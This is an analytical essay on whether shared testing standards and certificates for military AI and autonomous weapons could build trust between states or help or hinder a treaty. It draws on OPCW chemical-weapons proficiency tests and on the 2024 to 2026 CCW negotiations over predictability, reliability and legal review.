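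A laboratory needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the civilian standard for testing laboratories, and must normally take a proficiency test every year. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. A laboratory that falls short of these requirements can lose its designation, or keep it but receive no more real samples.

In each test, laboratories have to identify chemicals that the organisers have added to samples. The latest test, which ended in March 2026, used seven chemicals, according to OPCW (2026). Both Russian laboratories, including one run by the defence ministry, earned an A, as did the two Chinese laboratories and the Iranian, American and British ones. Markers grade the evidence as well as the answer. Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not support any of the identifications.

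Rivals also set and mark each other's tests. Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* reports that Britain's defence laboratory helped prepare the samples for the 56th test. Both Russian laboratories earned an A in that test. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes an earlier round in which a Chinese military laboratory marked the reports of 22 laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

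When samples from a real case leave the site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. The OPCW also mixes in control samples with known contents, and it does not disclose which laboratories took part. A government that disputed the result would therefore have to explain why separate laboratories, which may have included some in friendly countries, made the same mistake.

This arrangement came under strain after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, and Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, said that four laboratories had returned the same result. DW's *Salisbury attack* reports that Russia's foreign ministry refused to take the finding "on faith" unless Russian experts could examine the samples. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then cited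 a confidential laboratory finding of a second chemical agent. The OPCW replied that the chemical came from its own control sample and that the laboratories had correctly reported it (The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* reproduces the statement). Britain's ambassador complained that Russia had either hacked a laboratory or invented the claim, as PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports.

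Russia did well in the proficiency tests but still did not accept a result that incriminated it. However, the control sample let the OPCW publicly answer a specific technical accusation, which mattered to undecided governments.

### What would survive without the treaty

States could adapt the proficiency tests to military AI without signing a treaty or revealing a real weapon. An organiser could send identical copies of a target-recognition program to test ranges in several countries, with planted faults in place of added chemicals. The program might ignore ambulances, identify targets by their background, or fail against one type of decoy. A range would earn an A by finding and documenting all the faults.

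The ranges' reported error rates would be easy to compare. If the program's true error rate is 1% and each range tests it on 10,000 images drawn from the same pool, about 95% of competent ranges should report between 80 and 120 errors, so a range that reports 20 is doing something different from the others.

Accreditation would also be possible without the Chemical Weapons Convention, because ISO/IEC 17025 does not depend on it. The OPCW held its first official tests in 1996, a year before the convention took effect, but states had already signed it and the laboratories knew why they were practising.

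The rest of the system depends on the treaty, which obliges states to admit inspectors, gives the OPCW a secretariat and a budget, and requires parties to protect confidential information. Without real samples to analyse, a laboratory would lose only prestige if it were suspended. The convention also gives chemists a simple question, whether a prohibited substance is present, but no agreement defines a prohibited error rate for weapons. And a sample of nerve agent can prove a crime without helping anyone defeat the weapons of the state that made it, whereas a copy of a drone's software could help others defeat the drone.

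A treaty does not guarantee verification either. Experts examined 21 possible verification measures for the Biological Weapons Convention in the early 1990s, but the parties never agreed on an inspection system. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the failure to the many private organisations involved, the worldwide spread of the relevant skills, and the civilian uses of the research, all of which also apply to AI.

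Research published by Uppsala University (2026) suggests that lasting verification systems began when adversaries could not risk undetected cheating and had no other way to discover it. An enemy's unreliable drones rarely threaten a state's survival to that degree, so governments have less reason to open their test ranges than they had to open their missile bases.

In the meantime, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes of attack records, as Altmann suggests, and confirm later that a record was genuine, but it could not force a government to hand one over.

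### What a certificate could prove to allies, buyers and rivals

Allies could come closest to fully verifying a certificate. They can exchange secret test reports, send observers to each other's ranges and check the software before a joint operation. During the operation, staff at a shared headquarters would also see how commanders use it. But allies would have to be willing to do this, and many NATO armies still do not accept each other's tests of artillery shells.

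A buyer has the weapon and can repeat the trials. It can write the fingerprint of the approved software into the contract and refuse any update that comes without new trial results. Its own commanders decide where to use the weapon, so the remaining doubt is whether the seller has disclosed every weakness it knows about.

A certificate could credibly show a rival that a test range is competent, that its published method is sound, and that a particular drone stopped on time in front of witnesses. With sealed logs, a government could also prove after a disputed attack that nobody had altered the record, which might help calm a crisis. But the government could not yet prove to a rival that the drones in its depots run the certified software, because no two rivals share a chip that both trust.

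## Would standards help or hinder a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Rivals cannot yet verify each other's certificates, so a shared testing standard would begin as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce mistrust and accidental conflict. It could later become the technical basis for a treaty, or give governments an excuse not to negotiate one.

### Proposals for shared tests

In January 2021 CNAS warned of a race to the bottom on safety. A military that fears its rivals will field AI first may cut its own tests short, and its rivals may then do the same. CNAS suggested four ways to ease that pressure:

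- Leaders could stress the importance of testing in public and pay for proper test centres.
- Governments could publish how they test without publishing the results, as the United States does with its legal reviews of weapons.
- States could agree on international standards for good testing practice.
- Civilian scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety, much as the Americans and Soviets cooperated on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission in 1975.

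CNAS expected modest gains from a shared standard. Nobody could enforce or verify it, but states could adopt it without revealing secrets or giving up any capability. This makes agreement easier, but it also makes a state's signature weak evidence that it would accept a real limit.

CNAS also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. States would share information about autonomous ships and aircraft in disputed areas, and their officers would raise problems in regular talks or over a hotline. CNAS preferred rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, each navy could announce that its autonomous ships fire only after someone fires at them. If every navy did so, none would gain from shooting first. Keeping that promise requires software that can tell an attack from a flare or a sensor fault, and a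 shared test could check whether it can. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, had argued in 2020 for similar measures between China and the United States, but official talks on AI since then have produced little.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands launched in 2023, has published expert papers on turning principles into practice. Its final report, of September 2025, called on states to build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the design stage. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) found that governments widely accept that military AI is a technical subject, but that the specifics of how to regulate it are "consistently missing from the picture". The American-led Political Declaration goes further than most texts, with paragraphs on data sources,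 documentation, testing and safeguards against failure. Its supporters have set up a working group on assurance, which could draft a testing standard.

Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, proposes combining standards with law. States would ban a few of the most dangerous uses, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, and agree on non-binding standards for testing and for the controls that operators use. National laws and ethics boards would cover the rest. As evidence that voluntary rules can work, Chang cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their arms export controls. But its members mostly agree to restrict sales to outsiders, which is much easier than limiting their own weapons. Chang's plan would also leave the most disputed weapons, such as drones that hunt soldiers, to voluntary standards and the laws of the states that own them.

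### What the Geneva draft says about testing

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, already included several practices that a testing standard would cover. Before deploying a weapon, states "should" review whether it is lawful, test it with realistic simulations, and train its operators and commanders. They should also review any later change that significantly affects how it chooses targets.

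The December version did not mention reliability, but the chair restored it in the July 2026 draft, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That draft required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and the weapon's operation to be traceable and explainable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the meeting on 2 September, records Pakistan's delegate explaining why a commander needs all four properties. Predictability lets a commander anticipate what the weapon will do, and reliability means that it does so consistently. Traceability and explainability let investigators work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible.

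By then the chair had suggested removing the word "adequately" and requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable too. Turkey objected that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and France, Singapore and Australia also wanted a qualifier. The table shows the main disputes that day. The United Nations transcript of the afternoon session covers Australia, Mexico, Peru, Ukraine and Britain.

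| Passage | Who wanted changes | Who defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Russia wanted to delete the clause on modified weapons, and the United States wanted to narrow it. Turkey wanted "should" instead of "must". | Pakistan, Brazil, Ukraine, Peru, the ICRC |
| Testing | Ireland, Mexico and Australia wanted simulations to be "realistic" again. Britain wanted them only "when necessary". | Brazil, which warned against any wording that might allow tests in real operations |
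| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Russia called all but reliability unclear. India and Israel could accept the first two with a qualifier. The United States wanted to keep only an assessment of reliability. | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Peru, Armenia, the ICRC |
| Training | The United States said that other paragraphs covered it. Britain and Israel wanted to reword who receives it. | Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates |

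The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. It explained the four disputed terms more fully and changed the test for reviewing a modified weapon to whether the change was "material". The chair also removed a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making or stockpiling weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis for moving forward, and South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood.

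The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Turkey said for the record that the work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, as another United Nations transcript shows.

### Where standards could fill the gaps

The September drafts left the hardest words undefined, and a technical standard could define some of them. Russia said it could not agree to predictability, traceability and explainability without knowing what they meant, but offered to work on definitions. The international committee on AI standards, in which Russia has a vote, had already defined predictability, reliability and explainability in ISO/IEC 22989 in 2022. Using those definitions would either satisfy Russia or show that it had other objections. But they do not specify how predictable a weapon has to be, so governments would still have to agree on what "adequately" means.

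A standard could also help decide when a change is material. New Zealand's delegate pointed out that a state might need to review a change just to find out whether it needs a review. Testers could avoid this problem by running every new version of the software on the same images. If the old version made 100 mistakes on 10,000 images and the new one makes 160, the change is material, whatever its developers intended.

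The ICRC suggested that simulations should be representative of the expected operational environment "to the extent feasible". A standard could specify how to check this by comparing the simulator's predictions with results from field trials.

States that oppose a treaty will also negotiate on testing. Reliability drew the least resistance of the four terms, and the American proposal had states test weapons to assess it but did not require any particular level of reliability. Ukraine, which is at war and has strong reasons to field weapons quickly, also defended the clause. It said that any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon, which in effect describes an own-safety rule.

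A treaty on autonomous weapons could set technical requirements itself or refer to an outside standard. Ireland noted that the CCW's mine protocol already contains engineering parameters that go beyond general humanitarian law, and a protocol on autonomous weapons could have a similar annex. These parameters would be binding but hard to update, since the parties took 16 years to replace the first mine protocol. Engineers could revise an outside standard as the technology changes, but states might refuse to commit themselves to future rules that somebody else writes. Standards can also take a long time to write, and the aviation committees working on machine learning still had only a draft after six years.

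Experts can develop shared practices in the meantime. During the September session, UNIDIR held workshops in which delegates applied the laws of war to realistic scenarios involving autonomous weapons, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Engineers could turn such scenarios into common tests, and lawyers from several countries could record where they disagree about the right answers.

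Technical agreement may not lead to political agreement, though. In September the chair told a United Nations meeting that the draft had helped delegations move from political positions to detailed technical exchanges. In November Russia and the United States still resisted a mandate to negotiate.

### How standards could get in the way

A certificate could make a weapon look acceptable to people who would otherwise oppose it. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and its reasons go beyond accuracy. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. If a standard approved any weapon that mistook fewer than one civilian in 1,000 for a fighter, police could still use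 an approved weapon against a crowd, and people who believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person would object at any error rate. Yet the weapon's owner could present the certificate as proof that the problem was solved. About fifty states rejected a weaker CCW protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 because they feared it would make those weapons look acceptable.

Measurement can also turn governments against a weapon, as it did when researchers compared the M85 bomblet's test results with its record in Lebanon. Both the ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots defend the testing clauses, although the coalition wants all provisions that prevent harm to become legal requirements. Article 36 (2025), a British weapons policy group, counts predictability and reliability among the core elements of human control. These organisations want testing in addition to prohibitions.

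The objection is therefore strongest against a standard for weapons that target people, and much weaker against one limited to what lawyers call military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to these targets because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be protected again by the afternoon. Tanks and warships are also easier to test against than people, because the right answer is clear. The ICRC's two proposed legal limits, neither of which was in the July draft, would therefore make a testing standard easier to write and less likely to legitimise the wrong weapons.

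Engineers could also end up making moral decisions. Whoever builds a test set has to label a bus carrying troops as a target or a civilian vehicle, and each label affects the measured error rate. The usual reply, that engineers should design the method while governments choose the acceptable rate, is not enough because the definition of an error can matter as much as the limit, as it did with the M85's duds. It would be safer to publish the disputed examples and have government lawyers approve the labels before anyone runs the test. This would slow the work, and governments might prefer to leave out the difficult cases.

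States with many engineers would have more influence over a standard. Afina and Persi Paoli found that parts of the technical community do not hear about UN calls for advice on military AI, and that organisations in the Global South often lack the capacity to respond. Participation in the treaty talks is uneven too. By the last morning of the September session, 53 states had spoken in the formal meetings, and only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more, according to Automated Decision Research. But a small state can block a decision in the CCW, while in a standards committee it can easily lose the vote. Wealthier governments could reduce the imbalance, though not remove it, by paying for experts from poorer countries to take part.

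Finally, governments could use work on standards as a reason to delay a treaty. Stop Killer Robots argued in August 2026 that states already had a text to start negotiating from. A programme of technical meetings would make a delay like the five years the United States proposed look productive. CNAS itself warned that a broad code of conduct might weaken momentum for deeper cooperation, and that states unhappy with one forum might start another, as they have on cyber security.

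States had discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years without opening negotiations or agreeing on a testing standard, so opponents of a treaty clearly did not need standards as an excuse for delay. Standards would be more likely to delay a treaty if governments made it wait for a finished standard. Governments could avoid this by negotiating the treaty while developing the standard, and by agreeing that the treaty's prohibitions would not depend on any test result.

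### What the expert group can do by 2028

The November decision left open whether the instrument due by 2028 will be binding. Testing rules could be written into a protocol as legal duties with a technical annex, or into a voluntary framework as recommendations that refer to existing standards. The group may also propose prohibitions, but every paragraph will need the consent of the governments that objected to prohibitions in November.

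The testing clauses have a better chance of surviving than a ban on targeting people, so the most likely result is a text with some duties to test and review weapons but few new prohibitions. That is close to what critics of standards fear. The states that want a ban can also block such a text, and they would have to decide whether testing rules that Russia and the United States accept are better than no agreement. They might be, if the rules were binding and set measurable requirements. A voluntary promise to test "as appropriate" would add little to what these governments already say they do.

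Governments can write standards outside the CCW without its approval. In 2027, a technical group could start work on common definitions and a format for recording trials, and the diplomats could use whatever was ready by 2028.

### If a coalition goes first

States that want stronger rules could leave the consensus process, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text by September 2026. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW. That is a majority of its members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot force a decision. Automated Decision Research also counted 130 states that had expressed general support for a binding instrument since its monitoring began, a looser measure than the figure of about 100 reported from the November conference. Support was weaker among the states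 most active in the expert group. Of the 26 that spoke most in March, 13 supported a legal instrument, eight did not and five had taken no position.

A coalition of states could agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the CCW is unlikely to do. But the main military powers would probably stay out, as they did from the ban on cluster munitions. It would also be harder to check whether members were complying than it is with cluster munitions. Clearance teams can find unexploded bomblets, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one under remote control. Members would need agreed definitions, records of attacks and tests of whether a weapon stops when it should. The treaty would then depend on standards, so the fear that they might replace it would matter much less.

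A coalition could also adopt a testing standard without a ban, and this might affect countries that refused to join. If its members bought only weapons that came with full trial results, American, Israeli and South Korean manufacturers would have to run the trials to sell to them. This would influence manufacturers only if the members bought enough weapons, and the seven states that led the push for negotiations in 2026 could not create that much demand alone. They would need large European buyers such as Germany and France, and in November neither would commit to a fully binding protocol.
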